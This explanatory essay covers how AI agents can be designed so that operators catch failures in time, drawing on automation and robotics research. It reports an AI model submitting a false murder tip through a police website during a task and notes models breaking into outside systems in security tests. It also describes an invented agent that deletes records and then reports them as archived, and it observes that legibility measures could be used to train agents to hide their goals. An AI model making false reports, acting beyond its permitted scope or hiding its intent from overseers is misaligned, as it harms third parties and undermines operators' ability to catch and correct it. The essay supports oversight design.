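# Designing AI agents so that operators notice when something is going wrong

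## What an operator has to notice, and why operators miss it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands, filling in web forms and sending messages. Its operator is the person who supervises it and can stop it, correct it or take over from it. Operators have to rely on signals, meaning anything they can perceive that bears on whether the agent is going wrong, such as a line in a log, an alarm, a question from the agent, or a number that has stopped moving when it should be rising. Legibility for intervention is the degree to which an agent's behavior and messages let an operator recognize trouble in time to act. Before AI agents existed, psychologists and engineers had spent decades studying this problem in cockpits and control rooms, where they called the machine "automation".

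A recent case shows how long a problem can go unnoticed. On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one of those pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

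Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about it until then. They searched the site's records and found the tip marked as spam, so it had never reached a homicide investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

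Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among cases with "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the outcome, but the impact was minimal because the tip landed in a spam folder, and officials did not explain why it went there. The run probably looked fine to Anthropic, because the task was to perform example tasks on webpages and a completed form looks like success. A failure with no error message, failed check or other outward sign is a silent failure, and it is the hardest kind for an operator to catch.

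### From error to rescue

An agent's work starts to go wrong at some step, called the onset. For the operator to rescue the run, a signal of the error has to appear where they could perceive it. The operator then has to notice the signal, understand what it means, and stop the agent or undo its work. Each of these depends on the one before, so even a perfect stop button doesn't help an operator who misses the signal because they are looking at another screen.

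The links also have to fit inside a limited time. Lead time is the time, or the number of steps, between a signal and the point after which stepping in no longer prevents the harm. The condition for a rescue is then:

lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to act

The delay between onset and signal matters just as much, even though it is not on the right-hand side, because it shortens the lead time. If the harm becomes permanent 168 seconds after onset and the first signal appears 48 seconds after onset, the lead time is 120 seconds.

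Whatever harm there was in Philadelphia happened at the click that submitted the form. Any signal after that click gave even the fastest operator zero lead time to prevent the submission. Only an earlier signal could have done that, such as a plan preview, which shows the agent's intended steps before it carries them out. Later signals still had some value, since someone who noticed on July 19 could have asked the police to disregard the tip.

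In an invented example, a company asks an agent to archive 13,000 old customer records, which means copying them into an archive and then removing them from the live database. The agent misreads the instruction and deletes the records without copying them. Each step takes six seconds. The database keeps deleted records in a recycle bin, so the mistake is reversible until the agent empties the bin as part of its final cleanup.

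| Step | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 | Onset: the agent writes a script that deletes records without copying them |
| 14 | 84 | The script deletes the first batch of 500 |
| 20 | 120 | The operator's display updates: 3,500 records gone from the live database, none in the archive |
| 39 | 234 | The script deletes the last batch |
| 40 | 240 | The agent empties the recycle bin, and the loss becomes permanent |

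Every command runs, the database accepts it, and the agent finishes by reporting that it has archived 13,000 records. The only visible sign of a problem is the pair of counts at step 20, which show that the archive holds no records when it should hold 3,500. The lead time from that point is 20 steps, or 120 seconds.

Suppose the operator glances at the display 45 seconds after it updates, takes 40 seconds to work out why the archive is empty, and takes another 15 to find and use the stop control. The total is 100 seconds, which saves the records with 20 seconds to spare. An operator who is answering email and looks up after 90 seconds needs 145 in total and loses everything. The attentive operator also loses everything if the display updates only at step 30, because that leaves just 60 seconds. (These delays are invented, like the rest of the example; measured takeover times vary a great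 deal with the task.) The time needed to understand the problem is easy to forget. An archive count of zero could also mean that the display is slow or that the agent copies everything at the end, and an operator who has seen slow displays before may well assume nothing is wrong.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Noticing a problem is a judgment under uncertainty, and the standard terms for it come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that developed partly around radar. A hit is when the operator or an alarm flags a real problem, and a miss is when neither does. A false alarm is a warning given when nothing is wrong. The fourth case, staying quiet when all is well, is by far the most common and gets the least attention.

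How many of each occur depends on the observer's sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the observer can tell bad runs from good ones. The threshold is how much evidence the observer wants before reporting trouble. Two operators with the same sensitivity can produce very different records, because the one with the lower threshold gets more hits but also more false alarms.

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, quantifies the trade-off. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. An alarm that catches 90 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones has a d′ of about 2.9. With d′ unchanged, raising the threshold until the alarm flags only 1 percent of good runs lowers the share of bad runs it catches to about 73 percent. Reducing false alarms without missing more bad runs requires better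 evidence.

The share of warnings that are real also depends on the base rate, the share of runs or steps in which something is wrong. If 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, the same alarm, at its original setting, catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 good runs, so only about 15 percent of its warnings are real. If one run in 1,000 is bad, under 2 percent are real.

Real base rates for serious failures can be far lower than that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into outside organizations' systems during security tests. A first filter for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity, a rate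 of about one in 120 million transcripts.

A low base rate also changes what a sensible observer should do. In the theory, an ideal observer reports a problem only when the evidence favors "wrong" over "fine" by more than a certain ratio. That ratio is the odds that a run is fine, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the evidence has to favor "wrong" by about 5 to 1 when one run in 100 is bad, and by about 500 to 1 when one in 10,000 is. So an operator who has correctly learned that the agent is nearly always right should ignore weak signs of trouble, and will therefore miss more of the rare real failures. Some of the behavior described below looks like human weakness but may be this sensible response to a low base rate.

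### Why supervisors of reliable machines miss failures

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they regard operators as unreliable, then leave operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and both jobs get harder as the machine gets better. Operators lose skill without practice, yet the abnormal situations in which they take over call for more skill than usual. They also lose track of the system's current state. Bainbridge noted that process operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm to a failing system does not have time to do this.

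Two of Bainbridge's points apply almost directly to AI agents. First, when a computer decides faster than a person and takes more dimensions into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. Second, automatic control can hide a failure. A controller that keeps compensating for a leak holds the readings steady until it no longer can, and by then it is too late to correct the trend. An agent that works around an error and carries on hides the problem from its operator in much the same way.

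*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against concluding from all this that people are the weak part and should do less. Training, procedures, design and automation all treat human variability as a liability, it argues, yet few of these remedies would work without it. That seems right. In the archive example, nobody wrote a rule about comparing the two counts, so the rescue depends on an operator who finds an empty archive odd. Recognizing that dependence does not make the operator any more likely to be looking, though.

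People find it hard to keep watching for occasional events, even when they are trying. Bainbridge relied on wartime and postwar research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial one small step every second for two hours. Now and then it made a double step, which they had to report. The double steps were in plain sight, and the volunteers had nothing else to do. They still missed about 15 percent of them in the first half hour, and roughly a quarter or slightly more in each half hour after that.

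Besides getting bored, people who watch a machine seem to take in what they see less deeply than people who do the work. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, an older kind of AI program that recommends decisions. Participants worked at one of five levels of control, from doing everything themselves to leaving everything to the program, and then the program failed. Those with lower situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss of awareness to processing information passively rather than actively. Most important for agent design, participants under full automation could still report basic facts about the situation about as well as the others, but they did worse on what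 those facts meant. In terms of the rescue chain, automation had damaged understanding more than seeing, so a display that only shows the operator more facts wouldn't obviously help.

The natural remedy is to keep the operator doing part of the job, but this reduces performance while the automation is working. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, operators who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Because automation works most of the time, people tend to choose this arrangement even though it leaves operators least prepared for a failure.

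*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on trusting a machine too much. In a flight simulation, 24 participants kept a target centered and managed fuel while an automatic system handled engine malfunctions. They also had to watch the engine gauges and step in whenever the system missed a malfunction. For half of the participants, the system's reliability stayed constant across four 30-minute sessions, at either about 88 percent or about 56 percent. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the variable system caught 82 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 33 percent for those with the constant system. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

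A second experiment in the same paper removed the other two tasks. Participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. So the lapse happens partly because several tasks compete for attention. People shifted their attention from the task that seemed taken care of to the ones that weren't, which is largely what automation is meant to let them do. An operator with four agents running and a document open is in a similar position to the participants who had all three tasks.

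Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators sample their instruments, argued in 2003 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If an instrument almost never shows a problem, the best strategy is to check it rarely, and an operator who follows that strategy perfectly will still miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that the participant looked less often than an ideal observer would. This is a good objection, and the 33 percent figure alone does not rule it out. The distinction may not matter much for design. If operators miss failures because they are lax, better habits might help. If they miss them because they are allocating attention sensibly, telling them to be more vigilant means asking them to do their other work worse, so the agent, or something that watches it, has to produce a signal strong enough to pull their attention back. The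 same reasoning applies to permission prompts, which are requests to approve a particular action. Operators give these prompts less attention the more routinely they turn out to be harmless.

Aviation research also found crews who were looking at the right instruments but misunderstood what the machine was doing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this through the 1990s in airliners whose flight computers had many modes, so that the same input could do different things depending on the mode. In a 1994 study, they put 20 experienced airline pilots through simulated flights that tested their understanding of the flight management system. The pilots handled routine operations well. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the current mode and from gaps in their understanding of how the system worked, which showed up mainly in unusual, time-critical situations. Sarter and Woods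 called the resulting moments automation surprises and traced them to systems that can act without an immediate command from the crew and give weak feedback about what they are doing and will do next.

The standard illustration is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's consulting firm, list it as a *possible* mode error: the crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which was far steeper. On the usual account, the cockpit display abbreviated both settings to "33" or "3.3", with a small label for the mode. The crew therefore had a signal on the panel in front of them, but it did not stand out from what they expected to see.

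The archive example is similar. The operator and the agent understood "archive" differently, and a log line such as "processed batch 7 of 26" is true under both interpretations, so an operator who expects copying will assume the line describes copying.

There is less research on how people supervise AI agents in everyday work, but it suggests something similar. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers who use coding agents, nearly all of them several times a week. They set limits before a run, planned together with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and when code was hard to review, one shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The interviews are evidence of the developers'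 habits but can't measure how many errors they missed, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Relying on tests is reasonable and works for every error that some test covers, but in the archive example, a test that old records no longer appear in the live database would still pass.

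## The case for showing operators the agent's state, plans and reasons

One response to missed failures is to show operators more of what the machine is doing and why. Proponents think operators usually miss trouble because they get too little information from the machine, and that better displays and messages would fix much of what looks like inattention.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied airline crews, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that crews lose touch with an automated aircraft because it gives them almost no feedback while it works. He accepted Bainbridge's account of the symptoms but not the usual diagnosis of too much automation. One of his examples is a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little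 time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Norman then imagines two captains. One gives control to the autopilot, and the other to a first officer who flies by hand. The two situations are much the same to the captains, since neither is now flying the plane. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have started looking for a cause while the plane was still stable.

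Something close to this happened on a flight whose captain reported it to NASA in 1987. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it. The captain sent him back to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right and had the autopilot switched off. The plane began to roll. It was losing fuel from one wing and was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly compensating.

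Norman separates the effect of silence from that of automation by describing a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane came in too low over Cape Cod. The first officer called out the problem and the captain did not answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the first officer could not tell from the silence that anything was wrong with him. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

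One objection is that the crews in these cases already had the information. An autopilot of that kind turns the real control wheel, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen the correction growing. Norman concedes this, and reports that when he took part in an informal simulator repeat of the fuel leak, a crew member who had read the accident report still missed the turned wheel. He replies that feedback has to get people's attention, and that in each case no person or system had commented on the visible signs. I think his concession somewhat weakens the case for showing operators more, because it means that adding a number to a screen may achieve nothing.

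Norman did not think alarms could do this job. Each instrument buzzed or flashed at a single threshold, and the number of unreliable warnings had become a problem in itself. He wanted continuous, low-level feedback, like a crew's chatter, but admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Existing attempts either gave too little information or annoyed people with constant comments. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for growing rudder correction, but the next emergency would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly.

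An AI agent built on a language model can describe in ordinary words an oddity that no designer listed in advance, such as an archive that stays empty while the live database shrinks. Agents may not reliably notice and report such things, but the technical obstacle that Norman described is much smaller than it was.

Norman's explanation of why designers leave feedback out still applies. The machine works without it, so a designer asked for a working machine can consider the job finished. A script that deletes records runs just as well when nobody can see the archive count. Norman concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more intelligent, because it was capable enough to take over the work but not to handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He later made the same point about self-driving cars, warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

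### Three levels of transparency

Transparency means showing the operator what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. These three parts come from a model developed at the US Army Research Laboratory for soldiers who work with robots and planning software. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what an operator needs to know about an agent to decide whether to intervene. The model's structure comes from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and then predicts what will happen next.

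Here is what the archive agent might show at step 20 of its run.

| Level | What the model asks for | What the archive agent would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Goal: archive 13,000 old customer records. Now: batch 7 of 26. Next: the other 19 batches, then empty the recycle bin. Live database: 3,500 records removed. Archive: 0 records. |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "Archive" taken to mean "remove from the live database". Batches of 500 keep the database responsive. Emptying the bin frees storage. |
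| 3 | Predicted outcome, chance of success, uncertainty | In 2 minutes: live database 13,000 records smaller, archive still at 0, bin empty, records unrecoverable. Chance of a database error before then: about 1 in 50. |

The goal in the first row looks right because the agent uses the operator's own word for it. The two counts give the same clue as before, and the same innocent explanations could account for them. The stated reason rules those explanations out because it shows that the agent has misread the instruction. An operator who reads it knows to stop the run, restore the bin and explain what archiving means.

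The forecast exposes the mistake earliest and is the easiest to understand. Even without knowing how the script works, an operator can see that an archiving job shouldn't end with an empty archive. The agent could produce the forecast at step 12, when it writes the script, before it has deleted anything. That would move the signal from 48 seconds after onset to the onset itself and raise the lead time from 120 seconds to 168. The operator who was answering email needed 145 seconds in total, so they would save the records with 23 seconds to spare.

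All this depends on how the forecast is worded. "13,000 records archived" would be accurate as the agent understands the task but useless to the operator, because the agent that misread the task also writes the display and can repeat the misreading in every line. The forecast in the table works because it gives quantities that someone could count, and a designer would have to require that. The 1 in 50 figure doesn't help either, because it is the risk that the script will crash, and the real danger is that it will run without errors on the misread task.

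In Chen and colleagues' model, operators don't have to use the levels in order. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, and can look at the reasons later. Chen and colleagues argue for showing reasons because the operator may know things the agent doesn't. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later account of the model, gives the example of an agent that plans around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report, which the agent hasn't seen, that one constraint no longer matters, and tells the agent to drop it. If the agent had shown only the finished plan, the operator might never have realized that a better one was possible.

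I think the best argument for transparency is that it lets operators catch misread instructions. Somebody has to decide in advance what should trigger an alarm, but whether an instruction was misread depends on what the operator meant. Only the operator can judge that, and only if the agent shows how it interpreted the instruction.

Transparency is meant to help operators accept the agent's proposals when they are right and override them when they are wrong, not to make people trust the agent more. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that a display should lower trust when the agent is unreliable. Experiments on whether displays achieve this aim, discussed later, have had mixed results.

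Displays that show more take longer to read, and Chen and colleagues expect them to increase operators' workload. Their main suggestion is to draw the information so that an operator can take it in at a glance. On a map of unmanned vehicles, for instance, larger icons could mark the vehicles that would reach the target soonest, and fainter icons could mark those with the wrong equipment, so the operator sees why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle. Fuel could appear as a row of blocks with a red line at the refueling point, with the blocks a proposed plan would use colored in.

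Uncertainty is harder to display, and Chen and colleagues review conflicting research on how to do it. People are especially likely to misread extreme probabilities. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it moves the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of bare numbers. They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. I doubt that this last recommendation suits an operator whose job is to catch failures, because "a 95 percent chance of success" is easier to approve without scrutiny than "one run in 20 loses the data".

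### When behavior reveals the goal

Displays and messages are not the only signals an agent gives. People infer each other's goals from movement all the time, and in the early 2010s roboticists began to design robot motion with this in mind. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that sound alike. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer expects once they know the goal. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly from the motion. (This is narrower than legibility for intervention, since it concerns only the goal.)

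Their measure of legibility is

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g\* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, with both integrals running from t = 0 to t = T

where

- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the robot's whole path, and T is the time it takes;
- ξ₀→ₜ is the part of the path that the observer has seen by time t;
- g\* is the robot's actual goal;
- P(g\* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability the observer gives to that goal after seeing that much;
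- f(t) is a weight that shrinks as time passes, such as T − t, so that early recognition counts for more.

The integrals add up the values over the whole movement, and dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the observer was nearly sure of the right goal almost from the start.

To calculate the probability, the model assumes an observer who expects efficient motion. For each possible goal g,

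P(g | ξ₀→ₜ) is proportional to P(g) × exp(−[C + V(now, g) − V(start, g)])

Here P(g) is how likely the observer thought goal g was beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and V(x, g) is the cost of the lowest-cost route from point x to g. The bracket measures the detour, which is the extra cost of the whole trip compared with the best route if g were the goal. The exponential shrinks as the detour grows, so a bigger detour makes g less likely to be the goal.

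Take a robot hand with two cups 80 centimeters in front of it, one 20 centimeters to the left of center and one 20 centimeters to the right. It is going for the left cup, and the observer starts out thinking either is equally likely. Cost is distance, in units of 10 centimeters. The hand starts equally far from both cups, and the path so far is the same whichever cup it wants, so those terms cancel. Only the remaining distances matter:

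P(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−[distance to right cup − distance to left cup]))

Halfway along a straight path, the hand is 41.2 centimeters from the left cup and 50 from the right. The difference is 8.8 centimeters, or 0.88 units; exp(−0.88) is about 0.41, and 1 ÷ 1.41 gives 0.71. The table compares the straight path with a curved one that swings out to 30 centimeters left of center before coming back to the cup. It approximates the integral with three snapshots, weighted according to T − t.

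| Time elapsed | Weight | Straight: cm to left / right cup | P(left) | Curved: cm to left / right cup | P(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 61.8 / 65.0 | 0.58 | 60.2 / 75.0 | 0.81 |
| One half | 2 | 41.2 / 50.0 | 0.71 | 41.2 / 64.0 | 0.91 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 20.6 / 40.3 | 0.88 | 21.4 / 51.5 | 0.95 |

The straight path scores (3 × 0.58 + 2 × 0.71 + 1 × 0.88) ÷ 6, or 0.67, and the curved path scores 0.87. An observer learns more from the curved path after a quarter of the time than from the straight path after half.

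The curve is about 14 percent longer, though, and someone who already knew the goal would not expect it. They would expect the most efficient path, which here is the straight line. The experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, capped how surprising a path could be and tested the results on novices. Legibility rose within the cap, but beyond it people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

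The operator of an AI agent chose its goal and so assumes they know it. Suppose the observer in the example begins 99 percent sure that the robot wants the right cup. Halfway along the curved path, the evidence favors the left cup by nearly 10 to 1, which would convince a neutral observer. But because the prior odds were 99 to 1 the other way, this observer gives the left cup only about a 9 percent chance. An operator who is sure that "archive" means copying is in the same position. If it has never occurred to them that the agent might delete without copying, they aren't considering that goal at all, and no amount of evidence will raise its probability.

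Predictable behavior also helps this operator, because when the agent usually works in the same order, a departure from that order stands out. Legibility doesn't guarantee predictability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot whose goal is obvious can still violate expectations through jitter, abrupt replanning or an implausible recovery from an error. Those surprises are useful for catching trouble, as long as the agent behaves predictably when nothing is wrong.

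The same idea applies to software, with the order of steps in place of the shape of a path. The archive agent spends its first 11 steps on tasks such as listing old records, which would make sense whether it was going to copy the records or delete them. It could instead take one record through the whole procedure first, leaving the recycle bin alone, and then show the operator where the record ended up. This would take a few extra steps, just as the curve makes the robot's path longer, but it would reveal the misreading while the other 12,999 records were still untouched.

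### What later robotics added

Researchers have since applied the idea to whole sequences of actions, using planners that choose actions partly for what they reveal about the goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) traces this work and notes that it matters most when the robot and the observer have no other way to communicate. Legible actions are still useful when an AI agent can write messages. The archive agent's messages repeat its misunderstanding of the word "archive", but an operator who looks in the archive can see that it is empty, whatever the agent means by the word.

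Operators also need to know what the agent thinks they want. In shared control, where a person steers a robot arm with the robot's help, the robot has no goal of its own and has to guess the person's. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, and how much control it takes over shows how confident it is. Supervising an AI agent is more like this than like the original two-cup problem, because the most likely misunderstanding is about what the operator wants.

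A robot's motion should reveal what people nearby need to know for their own decisions. Someone walking toward a robot in a hallway cares which side it will pass on, but not much about where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares motion designed to reveal the robot's destination with motion designed to show which side it will pass on. By the same reasoning, an operator deciding whether to stop a run needs to see the agent's next irreversible action more than its final goal.

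Some robots can also show that they are failing. Many failures give no visible sign of what went wrong. For example, a robot that grips a cup too heavy for it simply stops, and a bystander can't tell what it was trying to do or why it stopped. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) addresses this with a method that calculates the motion the robot would have made if it had been able to, then searches for the closest imitation that keeps the hand where it is stuck. With the cup, the hand stays on the handle while the elbow rises, as if the robot were straining. The robot then reverses the motion and repeats the attempt twice more.

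Kwon and colleagues first had the software imitate the change in joint angles, but this moved the elbow down, which doesn't look like lifting. They then had the rest of the arm copy the direction the hand would have moved, which worked across several tasks. People who watched these attempts understood better what the robot was trying to do, and why it couldn't, than people who watched it repeat the failed action. A software agent could do something similar by reporting the step it attempted, the result it expected and the obstacle it hit, instead of just an error code. But the method starts only when the robot detects that it can't do the task. The archive agent never detects this, so it would have no failed attempt to show.

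Most of this research treats the human as a collaborator or a passer-by. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is about people supervising a robot. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 colored shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm onto the right course whenever they thought it was going wrong. The arm headed for the right hole in either 75 percent or 25 percent of trials, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

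Wang and colleagues found that people withheld necessary corrections more with the incompetent robot and were more prone to make unnecessary ones with the competent robot. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and let its mistakes through. People were also more sensitive to flaws in the competent robot's behavior when its motion was legible or predictable. These results fit poorly with the complacency experiments, although supervising one visible arm with nothing else to do is easier than watching gauges while flying. They suggest that operators interpret an agent's behavior in light of its record, so one person may correct a movement that another would let pass.

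*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the same observer model to plan paths that reveal a goal to some observers and hide it from others. Anyone with a measure of how much an agent's behavior reveals can also use it to train an agent to reveal less.

### Plan previews

Military displays had simple plan previews years ago. One control interface that Chen and colleagues describe drew a vehicle's proposed route as a dashed line, which became solid once the operator confirmed it. Software agents now preview their plans in text. In 2025 Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, a plan mode in which the agent could read files but not change them until the user approved a plan. Google's Deep Research tool, launched in December 2024, showed users a research plan they could edit before the search began.

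A preview is most useful after the agent has looked around enough to know what the job involves and before it changes anything. A plan written earlier will be generic ("find the old records, archive them, check the result"), and one written later will describe damage already done. If the agent waits for an answer, it can do no harm while the operator reads, so the lead time condition that applied to the archive run no longer matters for any error the preview exposes. An operator who takes ten minutes to notice the preview delays the job by ten minutes but doesn't lose 13,000 records.

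A good preview says what the agent takes the goal to be, which steps it will take, what those steps will touch, which of them it can't undo, and how it will know that it has finished. For the archive job, the misguided agent's preview might read:

- Goal: clear 13,000 inactive customer records out of the live database
- Steps: list the records, delete them in 26 batches of 500, empty the recycle bin
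- Affects: live customer database
- Can't be undone: emptying the recycle bin
- Finished when: a search of the live database finds no inactive records

This example includes most of the information in the transparency model, but presents it earlier. The operator can spot the wrong goal from the word "delete" and the missing copying step, although people are worse at noticing what is missing from a list than what is wrong in it. The "Affects" line helps because an operator who expects it to list the archive can check whether it does.

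Previews also help operators notice when an action has the wrong scope. Suppose the agent had understood archiving correctly but counted every customer without a purchase in the past year as inactive. The preview would list 31,000 records when the operator expected about 13,000, and the operator could question that number without reading the agent's code. If the preview showed only the rule, the error would be much harder to see, since "inactive customers" sounds right under either definition.

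A preview reflects what the agent saw when it made the plan, and conditions can change. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's observations may be incomplete or out of date. Windows change on their own, permission requests appear after the agent has formed its plan, and a tool's state may become visible only once the agent has used it. An agent that meets one of these surprises has to improvise, and the operator's approval then covers a plan the agent is no longer following. A sensible design would show a revised preview whenever the goal, the scope or the list of irreversible steps changed.

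Operators can't rely on a preview to reveal a mistake inside a single command. According to the survey, one checkbox or command argument (a value that tells a command what to act on) can have disproportionately large consequences. Suppose the operator corrects the archive agent, and its new plan is to copy the 13,000 records to the archive, compare the counts, and only then delete the originals. The plan is right, and the operator approves it. But when the agent writes the copy command, it gives the destination as "archive_test", a practice copy of the archive that the company wipes every Sunday. The records are copied there, the counts match, and the agent deletes the originals. The agent has done everything the preview listed, but the records will be lost on Sunday.

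A permission prompt for that command would at least have shown the wrong destination. The operator would still have had to notice five extra characters in a line that otherwise looked as expected, much as the Strasbourg crew would have had to notice a missing decimal point. A preview that listed every argument would also contain the error. But checking it properly would mean reviewing the script itself, and the agent often can't write the later commands until it has seen the results of the earlier ones.

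## The case for alerting operators only when something looks wrong

Displays, stated reasons and plan previews all take attention, and operators spend nearly all of it on runs in which nothing is wrong. An operator who reads 100 plan previews a day, at two minutes each, spends 200 minutes reading. If one run in 100 is bad, 198 of those minutes go to good runs. The rival view is that the agent, or a separate program that watches it, should interrupt the operator only when the evidence of trouble passes a threshold. Until then, the operator can do other work.

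Moray argued that operators can sensibly check a reliable instrument only rarely. This supports alerting them only when something looks wrong, because an alarm tells them when to look. Using a program to monitor also avoids the boredom that Mackworth's volunteers felt after half an hour.

But an operator who has stopped watching depends completely on the alarm. It has to go off when something goes wrong, and the operator has to respond even after months of its mistakes. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people respond to alarms that make mistakes, and the results have mostly been discouraging.

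### When most alarms are false

Nearly all the alarms in a safety-critical system can be false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that an air traffic system in West Africa produced 315 short-term conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, over 11 months, and that expert reviewers classified 313 of them as false. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings for aircraft en route were nuisances. Designers set the thresholds low because failing to warn of a collision is far worse than a false alarm. Since real conflicts are rare, most situations that trigger an alert are harmless.

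People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly to later ones or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured it in a simulated chemical plant. Fifty-six students did arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic checker showed a green or red light for each container of finished product. They had five seconds to send a container back for rework. In every group, the checker caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The groups differed only in the share of containers that were faulty, which ranged from about 5 percent to about 82 percent. As a result, the share of red lights that were correct ranged from 10 percent to 90 percent.

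By the second half of the experiment, students in the 10 percent group acted on only about 16 percent of red lights, while those in the 70 and 90 percent groups acted on almost all of them. Of the 35 students in the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten.

Ignoring the alarms was reasonable under the rules of the experiment. The penalty was the same for a missed fault and a needless rework, and the students had no other evidence about a container. When 10 percent of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all makes the right decision 90 percent of the time and gets more ordering done. But operators may carry the same habit into work where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

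Manzey and colleagues then let 80 new students open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. This check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even students whose red lights were false nine times in ten checked nearly all of them. In a third experiment, the check took about 14 seconds, and only 3 of the 60 participants ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. In a fourth, a heavier workload did affect how people responded. Checking also left less time for ordering. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students placed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 when checking was impossible.

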